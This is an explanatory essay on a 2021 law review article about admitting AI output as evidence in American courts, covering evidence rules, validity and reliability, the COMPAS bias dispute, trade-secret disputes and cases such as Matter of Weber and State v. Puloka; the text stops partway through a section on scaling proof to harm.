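# "Artificial Intelligence as Evidence" (2021): Grimm, Grossman and Cormack on admitting AI output in court

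## The article, its authors and the evidence law it starts from

In American trials, a party sometimes wants to use the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to prove a fact. A prosecutor may have a facial recognition match between the defendant's driving licence photo and a still from a shop's security camera. A bank facing a discrimination suit may have the risk score that led it to refuse a loan. Such output becomes AI evidence once a party offers it in court as proof, and the trial judge must then decide whether the jury may see it. Few judges can examine the system themselves, and the company that built it may refuse to show anyone how it works.

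*Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, by Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, is a guide to deciding whether to admit AI output in court. It appeared in December 2021 in the *Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property*, a law review (volume 19, pages 9 to 106). Paul Grimm, then a federal trial judge in Maryland, brought the perspective of someone who has to rule on whether evidence is admitted. Maura Grossman, a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada, is also an experienced lawyer. Much of her work concerns technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions on some of the documents collected for a lawsuit and then sorts the rest. Gordon Cormack, a professor in the same school, had published with her on how to evaluate such software.

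Grossman said she became alarmed about AI in criminal justice in May 2016, when she read an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into bias in software that predicts reoffending. She was speaking in a panel discussion that Grimm chaired, which Judicature International published as *Artificial Justice*. She added that she, Grimm and Cormack had spent about a year writing the article because American courts had not yet grappled with the evidence questions.

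Grimm, Grossman and Cormack wrote for lawyers and judges without technical training, and promised them something practical. They reported "few, if any" published opinions that considered the admission of AI evidence in any depth. The best-known American decision on an AI risk score, *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), concerned a judge's use of the score at sentencing, where the rules of evidence do not apply. A New Jersey appeal, *State v. Pickett* (2021), was closer to the issue. The court held that the defence should have the source code of the state's DNA analysis software so that it could test the program, but left the question of admission for later.

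Grimm, Grossman and Cormack argue that because "AI" covers many technologies, a judge cannot rule on AI evidence in general and has to ask about the particular system: what its makers built it to do, how they trained and tested it, and whether it gives accurate results consistently when used for the purpose before the court. Biased data, use beyond the original purpose, secrecy and inadequate testing can each cast doubt on the answers. A proponent who will not disclose enough for the other side to check the system, and cannot prove its quality in some other way, should lose the right to use its output. Judges should demand stronger proof when an error would have worse consequences. The authors consider the existing Federal Rules of Evidence adequate for this work "provided they are applied flexibly", and they base that flexibility on Rule 102, under which courts should read the rules so as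 to reach fair results and help evidence law develop. They concede that the rules are "not perfect for the task" and that more specific ones may come.

### What counted as AI in 2021

The authors did not try to define AI precisely. Grossman's working definition on the panel was that AI is whatever a computer can't do until it can, after which people call it software, as happened with spam filters. The article also uses DNA analysis as an example. Few people call it AI, but it poses the same kind of problem, in that no human can work through the program's calculation even though years of results have shown it to be dependable.

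Most of the systems Grimm and colleagues had in mind classify (is this email spam?), rank (which of these documents is most likely to matter?) or estimate a number (how likely is this person to reoffend?). Developers usually train them on old examples with known answers, and the systems then apply the patterns they learned to new cases. Many classifiers compute a score first, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. This matters in court because a face "match" may be a similarity score above a threshold somebody chose, and a different threshold could have given a different answer.

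The article's examples include facial recognition, recidivism scores, crime forecasts for police patrols, document review and the automatic transcription of voicemail. It says little about language models. A passage on fakes mentions GPT-3, which the authors call one of the most powerful to date, and describes a student who used it to produce a self-help blog within hours. By December 2026 general-purpose models generate text, images and software, and agents built on them carry out tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A court may therefore see output from a model that people use for thousands of purposes and that its makers did not design and test for any single task.

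### Validity and reliability

Most of the article relies on two technical terms. Validity is how accurately a system measures, classifies or predicts what it is meant to. Reliability is how consistently it gives accurate results in the same or similar circumstances.

Suppose a program estimates people's ages from photographs. Given ten pictures of a forty-year-old taken within a minute, it produces estimates between thirty and fifty, with an average of forty. If the program does equally well with other faces, it is valid on average, and a shop could use it to find the typical age of its customers. It is not reliable, because any one estimate may be off by ten years. A court is in a worse position than the shop because it will usually have only one estimate of one person.

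The article describes reliability in two ways, which give different answers in the opposite case. Suppose a program overestimates everyone's age by exactly ten years. In the body of the article, Grimm and colleagues describe reliability as getting the same result under the same circumstances, so the program is reliable but inaccurate. The abstract refers to consistently *accurate* results, and by that standard the program is neither accurate nor reliable. The abstract's wording suits a courtroom better, because an error shouldn't be admitted as evidence just because it is consistent. But an engineer who testifies that a system is "99 percent reliable" may mean only that its results are consistent, so a lawyer should ask which meaning is intended.

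The authors also divide validity into parts, using distinctions from research on social data. Construct validity is whether the data measure what people think they measure. There is reason to doubt this if the age program learned from ages that users typed into dating profiles. Internal validity is whether the conclusion follows from the measurements. External validity is whether the findings carry over to other situations, for instance from studio portraits to grainy security footage.

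Lawyers use "reliability" more broadly than engineers do, usually to mean trustworthiness, which includes both accuracy and consistency. This usage fits Rule 702, the federal rule on expert witnesses. The rule requires the judge to decide whether an expert's methods are "reliable" and has no separate test for accuracy, but a method that is consistent and wrong still cannot pass. "Legal reliability" is a convenient name for this wider sense, to distinguish it from the engineers' sense.

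### Judge, jury and the rules

In a jury trial the judge decides what evidence the jurors may hear, and the jurors decide what happened and how much weight each item deserves. Without a jury, the judge does both. The parties gather the evidence themselves, since American procedure is adversarial and the judge does not investigate. Whoever offers an item is its proponent and has to show that it is admissible. Every state has its own evidence code, some nearly identical to the Federal Rules and some quite different, but the basic ideas recur in all of them. Five federal rules matter most here:

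- Rule 401: evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable.
- Rule 402: relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule keeps it out, and irrelevant evidence is never admissible.
- Rule 403: the judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof.
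- Rule 901: the proponent must authenticate an item, which means producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the proponent claims it is.
- Rule 702: a qualified expert may give an opinion if it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

### How sure the judge has to be

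Whether evidence is admissible often depends on a preliminary fact, such as who wrote a letter or whether a laboratory method works. Rule 104 divides these facts into two groups, and the proponent's burden is much heavier for one group than for the other.

Under Rule 104(a), the judge alone decides whether evidence is admissible, and may consider material that the jury could not hear. The proponent must prove the facts that admissibility depends on by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. In its note to the 2000 amendment of Rule 702, the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the evidence rules said that Rule 104(a) governs the admissibility of expert testimony. The note appears with the current text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The committee added that the proponent must show that the expert's opinion is reliable in the legal sense,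 but need not prove that its conclusion is correct.

Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on another fact. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, quotes the drafters' 1972 example of a letter that appears to come from Y and that a party offers as Y's admission. The letter proves nothing unless Y wrote or authorised it. The judge decides only whether the party has presented enough proof for a jury to reasonably find that Y did. Authentication under Rule 901 normally follows this procedure, according to the original committee note in the U.S. Code (2011).

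Suppose a witness swears that the handwriting in a letter is Y's, and Y denies it. After hearing both, the judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Y wrote the letter. The letter still goes to the jury, because reasonable jurors could believe the witness. If the proponent then calls a handwriting expert, and the judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the expert's method is reliable, the expert may not give the opinion. The two standards lead to different results at the same level of doubt because the jury ultimately decides who wrote the letter, while the judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable.

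The difference makes sense because jurors who conclude that Y never wrote the letter will ignore it without help, but they are much less able to discount a technical opinion whose method they cannot assess. Grimm and colleagues cite *United States v. Frazier*, a 2004 federal appeals decision in which the court warned that expert evidence can be powerful and misleading for that reason.

AI evidence can be offered under either Rule 702 or Rule 901. If an expert relies on a face match in giving an opinion, the judge applies Rule 702. If the proponent offers the match as the product of a machine, with a witness to authenticate it, it may have to pass only the lighter test of Rule 901, apart from relevance and Rule 403. Because of this difference, Grimm, Grossman and Cormack want judges to borrow the tests for expert methods (the "Daubert factors") when authenticating AI evidence. They correctly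 describe the ordinary authentication standard as proof from which a reasonable factfinder *could* conclude that the item is more likely than not genuine, but then shorten this to "a mere preponderance", 51 percent, slightly better than a coin toss. The shortened version suggests that the judge must be 51 percent sure the item is genuine. Rule 104(b) does not require that, so the gap between the ordinary standard and the expert test is wider than the coin toss comparison implies.

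Rule 702, which they quote, has changed since the article appeared. Since 1 December 2023, it has expressly required the proponent of expert testimony to show the judge that the rule's conditions are "more likely than not" met. The version printed in the article lacks those words. In principle the standard was the same before, as the 2000 note shows, but many courts had misapplied it. In a memorandum quoted in the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*, the committee's chair, Judge Schiltz, explained that judges had to look for the standard of proof in case law because Rule 104(a) does not mention it, and that the Supreme Court's leading decision on experts put it in a footnote. The amendment also changed the last condition from whether the expert "has reliably applied" the methods to whether the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of them.

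Rule 104 may be the next to change. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended releasing amendments to Rules 104(a) and 104(b) for public comment, and the draft appeared in August. According to Berman, Rule 104(a) would state the preponderance standard explicitly for the first time. Rule 104(b) would drop "conditional relevance", which the committee finds confusing, and the judge would ask of all evidence whether the jury "could reasonably find" it relevant. The committee considers this the same as the current standard, so even if the draft becomes law, a judge will still have to be persuaded that an expert's method is reliable, but not that a letter is genuine.

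## Finding out whether an AI system is valid and reliable

Grimm and colleagues offer a list of questions that judges and lawyers can use to learn about a system. The first four cover what problem the developers wanted the system to solve, how they built it, whether anyone tested it sufficiently, and whether the proponent can explain how it works. Judges can now also consult *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, a bench card from the National Center for State Courts with suggested questions about output that both sides agree came from an AI system.

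### The purpose of the system

The proponent should produce a document written before the dispute, such as a specification or user manual, that states the system's purpose. The judge can then compare that purpose with the fact the proponent wants to prove. Showing that hundreds of police departments use the system is not enough, because it doesn't show what they use it for or whether anyone checked that it works for that purpose.

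COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores people's risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains that most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at jail, and the software turns the answers into several scores, including one for violent reoffending. Its makers designed it to assess what treatment offenders needed. Courts then began to use it for bail and pre-trial release, and later for sentencing, although nobody had validated it for those purposes. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the investigation that had alarmed Grossman, described courts using such scores at every stage of a criminal case, from setting bond amounts onwards.

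Grimm and colleagues use the term "function creep" for the gradual extension of a system beyond its original use. The developer of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and had wanted to stay away from the courts, but had "gradually softened". A change of use matters even if the scores stay the same. If a treatment programme sets its threshold too low, some people attend a course they don't need. The same threshold in a bail hearing may keep people in jail who would have committed no crime.

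Some new uses are benign. Australian officials used a national face database, built for another purpose, to identify people who had lost their documents in bushfires. Grimm and colleagues find this "arguably" laudable, but still want lawyers and judges to check that an expanded use is lawful and has empirical support. This question is harder to ask the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, who had no single task in mind, so the proponent will need evidence about the particular task, whatever the product's general reputation.

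### Development and bias

The next questions are what data the developers used, whom the data describe, what outcome they trained the system to predict and which characteristics it takes into account. An assurance that the training data were "national" provides little information. COMPAS compared offenders with a national sample, but an expert in the *Loomis* case testified that the court did not know whether the people in that sample came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

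Bias can enter at several points. Facial recognition software has had difficulty with Black women's faces because the training images included too few of them. One health-care algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need, but less had been spent on Black patients, so they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Deleting race from the data does little to help if other items stand in for it. The COMPAS questionnaire asks about arrests for drug possession, and American police arrest Black people for this far more often than White people, although rates of drug use differ little. COMPAS's developer admitted that leaving out items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the scores less accurate.

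ProPublica's reporters tested the tool in Broward County, Florida. They obtained scores for over 7,000 people whom police there had arrested in 2013 or 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Grimm and colleagues report these error rates:

| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled high risk, as a share of those who did not reoffend | 44.85% | 23.45% |
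| Wrongly labelled low risk, as a share of those who did reoffend | 27.99% | 47.72% |

They describe both gaps as "twice as likely". That is about right for the first row, but the second is closer to 1.7 times.

ProPublica's figures have drawn serious criticism, which Grimm and colleagues cite in footnotes without explaining. In their September 2016 rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories, treated a difference in average scores as proof of bias, and ignored established standards for testing whether an assessment is biased. They also thought ProPublica had made too much of a statistically weak result in a large sample. Using ProPublica's own data, they found that Black and White defendants in the same risk category were rearrested at roughly equal rates. In the high-risk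 category the rates were 73 percent for White and 75 percent for Black defendants, and in the medium category 53 and 56 percent. The gap was wider among low-risk defendants, at 29 and 35 percent.

A tool is calibrated if its categories carry the same risk for each group. Calibration and equal error rates both sound like fairness, but a tool generally cannot have both if one group reoffends more often than the other. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 70 percent of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 30 percent of those labelled low risk.

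| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 500 |
| Labelled high risk | 250, of whom 175 reoffend | 500, of whom 350 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 750, of whom 225 reoffend | 500, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 75 of 600 (12.5%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Wrongly labelled low risk | 225 of 400 (56%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

The labels mean exactly the same thing in both groups, yet harmless people in group B are more than twice as likely to get the wrong one. Group B has more people who reoffend, so more of its members land in the high-risk category, and 30 percent of that category is always harmless. In general:

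share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the group's base rate of reoffending, v is the share of high-risk labels that turn out right, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, the result must differ between them, unless the tool never gives a false alarm.

In the Broward data, 39 percent of White and 52 percent of Black defendants were rearrested, so even a roughly calibrated tool would be expected to produce the pattern ProPublica found. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, made the same point in its *Response to ProPublica*, where it faults the journalists for using statistics that ignore base rates. The difference in base rates doesn't make the error rates false, or unimportant to someone who was never going to reoffend. Grimm and colleagues warn that judges may have to choose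 between accuracy and fairness, but the COMPAS dispute is mostly about two kinds of fairness, calibration and equal error rates, and a lawyer should ask for the figures on both.

Two weaknesses in the data affect both sides. First, rearrest is only a stand-in for reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a tool can be well calibrated for rearrest but not for reoffending. Second, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the data inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting it has little effect on the error rates in ProPublica's table but lowers the share of people labelled high-risk who were rearrested, so the rearrest rates that Flores and colleagues calculated from the same files are probably too high.

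Flores and colleagues' first objection to ProPublica is that it tested the COMPAS reoffending scales on defendants awaiting trial. They maintain that these scales suit only people under supervision after their cases have ended, and COMPAS has a separate scale for pre-trial defendants. But Broward County was itself giving pre-trial defendants the reoffending scales, so if the objection is sound, the county was using them outside their purpose too.

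### Testing

American law has no general approval process for AI systems like the one for new medicines, so a system may reach court without any independent test. In a 2013 study that Grimm and colleagues cite, Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh examined 19 risk assessment tools and found that for most of them, only one or two studies had checked validity, often conducted by the tool's developers. The party offering the AI evidence should hand over the test results, say who ran the tests and under what conditions, and show that those conditions resemble the ones in the case. A single accuracy figure from a sales brochure is inadequate even if it is true, because the figure depends heavily on what the testers counted.

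Cormack had an example from his own voicemail. In 2014 his credit card stopped working in Australia, and he later found that his bank had left him a message. The software transcribed the bank's name, TD Canada Trust, as "T. V. Canada Trust" in one place and "P D, Canada Trust" in another. The authors counted 120 words in the message and about 100 correct in the transcript, an accuracy of 83 percent. The count depended on some arbitrary choices, such as whether "TD" is one word or two and whether a telephone number is one word or ten.

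An accuracy of 83 percent is probably good enough to establish that the message told Cormack his bank urgently wanted to speak to him about his card. The software also got the bank's telephone number right, but at the same error rate, with one digit in six wrong and errors falling independently, it would transcribe an eleven-digit number correctly only about 13 percent of the time. One transcript also does not establish how well the software does on others.

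Even a perfect transcript might not prove that Cormack had notice, because a spam filter blocked the message and he found it only after telephoning the bank. A party relying on the transcript would have to show that he received the message, where the call came from, which version of the software transcribed it, and that the text in court matches what the software produced.

Overall accuracy is most misleading when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 will commit a violent crime. A program that labels everybody harmless is 99 percent accurate but finds none of the 100. A second program flags 90 of them, along with 495 harmless people. It is far more useful, although it is only 95 percent accurate. Its recall, the share of violent offenders it finds, is 90 percent. Its precision, the share of the 585 flagged people who will commit a violent crime, is just 15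 percent, and this is the figure a judge needs when considering one flagged defendant.

Larson and colleagues reported that COMPAS "correctly predicted" reoffending 61 percent of the time and violent reoffending 20 percent of the time. Both figures measure precision, though the wording suggests overall accuracy. Among people the tool marked as likely to commit a violent crime, one in five did.

Accuracy tests also need to be repeated to see whether the same input gives the same result. The New York judge Jonathan Schopf tried this himself in *Matter of Weber* (2024). A trust beneficiary had accused the trustee of keeping a house in the Bahamas too long. His expert witness had used the chatbot Microsoft Copilot to cross-check the calculation of his losses, but could not remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked.

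Schopf asked Copilot to calculate what $250,000 invested in a Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000 on three court computers, and none of these matched the expert's number.

The three answers lie within about 0.3 percent of one another, and Schopf acknowledged that the variations were not large. He thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question, which seems fair for a calculation with one right answer. But he did not work out the right answer, so his experiment tested consistency but not accuracy. All three figures could have been wrong by much more than 0.3 percent. He also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable. Its replies recommended checking by experts, and he took them as a sign that its developers saw the need for human supervision, though a chatbot's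 description of itself is poor evidence of whether it is reliable.

Schopf had already rejected the expert's calculations for other reasons, including that they started more than three years before the trust owned the house. He still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method, which is New York's test for scientific evidence. He contrasted Copilot with the DNA software in *People v. Wakefield*, which New York's highest court had accepted in 2022 after experts explained its formulas and pointed to peer-reviewed studies. Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, thought a special rule for AI unnecessary, because an expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to disclose it too. He has a point about *Weber*, since an expert who can't say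 what he asked a tool hasn't shown his work, whether or not the tool is AI.

Good test results can also mislead if the developers knew the test. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Grimm, Grossman and Cormack apply this to benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which developers compare systems. Once a benchmark is public or used repeatedly, developers end up improving the score rather than the ability it was supposed to measure, sometimes without intending to. Grimm and colleagues compare this to a college exam whose questions the students have already seen. Their other example is Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently during emissions tests.

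The danger is acute for language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions and answers. So a lawyer should ask when the developers first saw the test material and how often they had used it. The most useful results come from testing the system on new examples that resemble the evidence in the case, marked by somebody independent of the developer.

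### Explaining the system

The fourth question draws on a 2020 draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It sets out four principles:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for all its outputs.
- Meaningful: the people who use the system can understand its explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly describes how the system reached its output.
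- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, or when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The third principle is easy to neglect. A bank's software could give a missed payment as the reason for refusing a loan, which any customer would understand, when the actual reason was the customer's postcode. Grimm and colleagues note that people, too, are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards.

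Many modern systems cannot meet these demands in full. A neural network learns an enormous number of numerical settings, and even its developers may be unable to explain its mistakes. One network, for example, mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should avoid black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models whose inner workings people can follow. Others compare opaque systems to medicines that doctors prescribe because trials have shown them to be safe, even though the doctors don't fully understand how they work.

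Grimm and colleagues seem to accept two positions that can conflict. In their technical discussion, they conclude that establishing validity and reliability matters more when a system is opaque. In their advice to judges, they write that a judge should not admit a system's output if its proponent cannot explain how the system operates in a way the jury can understand. Taken literally, the advice to judges would exclude a face match from a thoroughly tested neural network, even though the technical discussion would support admitting it.

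The two are compatible if "how the system operates" means how it works in general. An expert could tell a jury that the software turns each face into a list of numbers, measures how close two lists are and reports a match above a chosen threshold. The expert could also say how often it makes mistakes with photographs of similar quality. This wouldn't explain why these two faces came out as similar, but it would give jurors something to weigh, and "Artificial Intelligence as Evidence" does speak of explaining programs "even if only in general terms". This reading is better than the literal one because a fluent explanation of an untested system should reassure nobody. A proponent who can neither describe the method nor provide test results has given a bad answer on any reading.

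### Trade secrets

Often the proponent cannot answer questions about an AI system because its developer keeps the answers secret. In *Loomis*, COMPAS had rated Eric Loomis high risk, and the judge sentenced him to eleven years in a case arising from a drive-by shooting. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, refused to reveal how it weighted the factors, so Loomis argued that he could not check the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and could argue that other information showed the score was wrong. It allowed sentencing judges to use COMPAS if they received written warnings about its secrecy and limitations.

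This does not address what Loomis was asking for, because correct answers on the questionnaire do not show that the formula gives them the right weight. Grimm and colleagues add that the court never considered why Northpointe would have needed more than a protective order, which lets the other side see confidential material but restricts how they may use it.

Grimm, Grossman and Cormack prefer two other decisions. In *Houston Federation of Teachers*, a school district used a vendor's secret algorithm to score teachers and help decide whose contracts to renew. The court refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim before trial. It reasoned that without the algorithm and data, teachers could not verify their scores and might lose their jobs by mistake. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court reasoned that without the source code, the defendant would be "blindly accepting the company's assertions"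 about the DNA software, and the judge could not make an informed ruling on its reliability. The court ordered disclosure of the code under a protective order.

In all three cases, a public body used a system against an individual, who could invoke the constitutional right to due process. A company suing another company usually has no such claim, so Grimm and colleagues base their general rule on the law of evidence. They argue that a judge cannot decide whether AI output is relevant, or likely to mislead a jury, without knowing how well the system works.

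If the developer claims a trade secret, Grimm, Grossman and Cormack would have the judge require the proponent either to disclose the underlying information under a protective order or to show in some other way that the system is valid and reliable. A proponent who does neither cannot use the evidence. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, still recommend protective orders for such disputes.

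"Artificial Intelligence as Evidence" does not specify what the "other way" might be. An independent laboratory could run the system on cases with known answers without seeing the code, and for a neural network the results may be more informative than the code. The other side would still need to see the test data or run its own tests. Otherwise it would have to trust the proponent's laboratory instead of the developer.

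The rule can be hard on a proponent who only bought the system. A police force cannot make a vendor open its software to inspection, but it would still lose the evidence. It has some power before it signs the contract, and in 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, recommended that public bodies make vendors waive trade secrecy at that point.

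## Applying the Federal Rules of Evidence to AI output

### Relevance and Rule 403

A judge can act on what they have learned about a system's purpose, data and testing only if a rule allows it. The first test is relevance, which excludes very little because Rule 401 requires only "any tendency" to prove or disprove a fact. Suppose a program that compares faces picks the right one of two men 55 percent of the time. Its choice is weak evidence, but it is relevant because it shifts the odds slightly. Only a program that did no better than chance would fail the relevance test.

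Grimm and colleagues accept that a lawyer could defend untested AI evidence in this way, because Rule 401 does not require perfection. They still conclude that invalid or unreliable systems have "insufficient tendency" to prove disputed facts. That is true of a useless system but not a mediocre one, and nobody knows which an untested system is. Courts must therefore rely mostly on Rule 403 to decide whether to admit such evidence.

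Rule 403 also leans towards admission. A court can exclude evidence under the rule only if its dangers substantially outweigh its value, and prejudice counts as a danger only if it is unfair. Every party offers evidence to hurt the other side's case, so harm alone is no objection. Prejudice is unfair when it pushes jurors towards an emotional decision or towards using the evidence in a way the rules forbid. With AI evidence, the more likely danger is that a number will mislead jurors. A "92 percent match" may be a similarity score, but a juror could easily take it to mean a 92 percent chance that the man in the picture is the defendant.

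A judge cannot do this weighing without knowing how the program works. The judge has to know what the score measures and how often matches at that level are wrong to see how much the match proves and how badly jurors could misunderstand it. Unless the lawyers supply this information, the judge is in what Grimm and colleagues call "a battle of wits unarmed". They think the danger is greatest when AI output is the main proof of something a party must establish to win.

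### Who can authenticate AI output

Authentication depends on what the proponent claims an item to be. With a letter, the claim is usually about who wrote it. With AI output, the claim could be that the program produced the result or that the result is accurate. A technician who ran the program can quickly establish that it produced the result. Grimm and colleagues require proof that the result is accurate, because the proponent wants the jury to believe it, and much of their argument depends on this requirement.

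Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of how to authenticate evidence, and Grimm, Grossman and Cormack consider two of them best suited to AI. One is Rule 901(b)(1), under which a witness with knowledge testifies that the item is what the proponent claims. Rule 602 limits such witnesses to what they know personally, which is a serious obstacle when many people built the software.

Their example is BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software looks for signs of epidemics in medical bulletins, livestock reports, airline flight information and many other public sources. In December 2019 it accurately predicted where the COVID-19 virus would spread. The team that developed it included engineers, ecologists, geographers and veterinarians, and they spent over a year training it to detect 150 pathogens. If a party offered one of its forecasts at a trial, an engineer could explain the code but might know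 nothing about the quality of the livestock reports, while a veterinarian could assess the reports but might not understand the code.

The proponent could call several witnesses: a data scientist to describe the training data, a developer to explain what the algorithm takes into account, and a technician to say how they ran it and what came out. Alternatively, the proponent could call one expert, who would not need personal knowledge because Rule 703 allows experts to rely on facts learned from others. Those facts need not be admissible if experts in the field would reasonably rely on them. An expert who had studied BlueDot's records and test results could therefore testify about the whole system, but reading only the sales brochure would not be enough. The expert must also satisfy Rule 702, a stricter test than the other witnesses would face.

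The other route, Rule 901(b)(9), calls for evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". The wording supports the authors' view that accuracy is part of authentication, at least for a proponent who chooses this route. The proponent still has to find a witness who can describe the system and prove that it is accurate.

Rule 902(13) lets the proponent replace the live witness with a written certificate from a qualified person. Grimm and colleagues insist that the certificate must contain everything the witness would have had to say in court. A vendor's one-page statement that its software is accurate and widely used would not be enough, because live testimony limited to those two claims would not be enough either. Grimm and colleagues are right to be strict, because the other side can't cross-examine a certificate, and accepting boilerplate would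 let the proponent easily avoid every question about testing.

### Borrowing the Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court set out considerations for judging whether an expert's method is trustworthy. They are:

1. whether anyone can test the technique or theory, or has done so;
2. whether other specialists have reviewed it and it has appeared in print;
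3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether there are standards and controls for using it;
5. whether the relevant scientific or technical community generally accepts it.

These factors belong to the law on experts, so a proponent who calls no expert could say that they do not apply. Grimm and colleagues answer by citing Rule 102, the basis for their call for flexibility. They argue that judges should borrow the method they already have for assessing technical accuracy, because authenticating AI output requires, in their view, showing that the system is accurate. They treat output as authentic if the system does well on the five factors, since such a system does what its proponent says it does, but not if the system has not been properly tested, its method is secret or its error rate is high. They advise lawyers to satisfy as many of the factors as they can, so a weakness on one need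 not keep the output out of evidence.

The borrowed test moves a decision from the jury to the judge. If a vendor's engineer testifies that a face-matching system is accurate but the judge thinks it probably isn't, the match can still go to the jury under the ordinary standard, as a letter of doubtful authorship can. The judge would exclude the match under the borrowed test.

The practical case for the change is good. Jurors are no better at judging a neural network when no expert explains it, so a proponent who calls no expert should not face an easier test. The legal case is weaker, because Rule 102 is a guide to interpreting the other rules, and Rule 901(a) already sets a standard of evidence "sufficient to support a finding". Requiring the proponent to persuade the judge instead looks more like amending the rule than interpreting it. Thomson Reuters reports that Grossman and Grimm later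 proposed writing parts of the *Daubert* test into the rules. Until the text changes, a judge unwilling to stretch Rule 901 can still use the five factors under Rule 403 to estimate how much the evidence proves and how far it might mislead.

### An enhanced video in a murder trial

The Washington case *State v. Puloka* shows that ordinary authentication would achieve little. A bystander filmed about ten seconds of a 2021 shooting on an iPhone, and prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, he said the video would show that he had tried to calm the situation and fired in self-defence. The original recording was already in evidence, but it was blurred, so his lawyers also offered a sharper version that a filmmaker made with Topaz Video AI.

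The filmmaker could truthfully say that he had made the exhibit from the bystander's recording, but he did not know what videos the developers had used to train the program or whether it used generative AI. He agreed that the program's algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

The prosecution called a certified forensic video analyst. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch reports the analyst's testimony that Topaz had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold, which means that the camera had recorded at most about one in sixteen of the pixels on the screen. Ordinary enlargement adds pixels too. The "nearest neighbour" method, for example, gives each new pixel the value of the closest recorded one. The important difference from Topaz is that any analyst can repeat that calculation and get the same picture. Topaz predicted what the missing detail should look like from patterns in other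 footage. The analyst said that it had changed the shapes and colours of objects and removed information from the original.

In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced version. Washington uses the older *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted in the relevant field. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the judge took that field to be forensic video analysis, where nobody had reviewed the method or could reproduce its results. The choice of field mattered because film-makers do use such tools. An expert's own assurance that the field accepts a method is not enough either. In *Matter of Weber*, the New York case about Microsoft Copilot, the expert insisted that his profession generally accepted AI tools for drafting reports. He could not name a publication to confirm it, according to Expert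 Witness Profiler's *Trust and Estate Expert Witness’ Copilot-Generated Damage Estimate Rejected*.

The *Puloka* judge also relied on Washington's versions of Rules 401, 403 and 702. He held that the enhanced video was irrelevant because it did not faithfully show what had happened. This is hard to reconcile with the low bar in Rule 401, since even a distorted picture of a shooting may make some account of it more likely. His reasoning under Rule 403 is stronger. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes his concern about "a muddling of eyewitness testimony" and a time-consuming "trial within a trial" about the software.

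The *Daubert* factors would probably have led to the same result. The defence had no tests of the program for forensic use, no review by forensic analysts and no error rate. A working group that sets standards for digital evidence had cautioned against such tools. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, Resch quotes a March 2024 forum post in which even the developer, Topaz Labs, strongly advised against using the program for any forensic or legal purpose.

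The jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. He received a life sentence without parole. The ruling does not bind other courts, but according to Resch, no published American decision had approved AI-generated enhancement as trial evidence by the end of 2025.

### Should the proof rise with the harm?

Grimm and colleagues want judges to demand more than "an evidentiary coin toss" when a mistake would be serious. The more harm an error would do, the more strongly the proponent should have to establish validity and reliability. They illustrate this with two scenarios.

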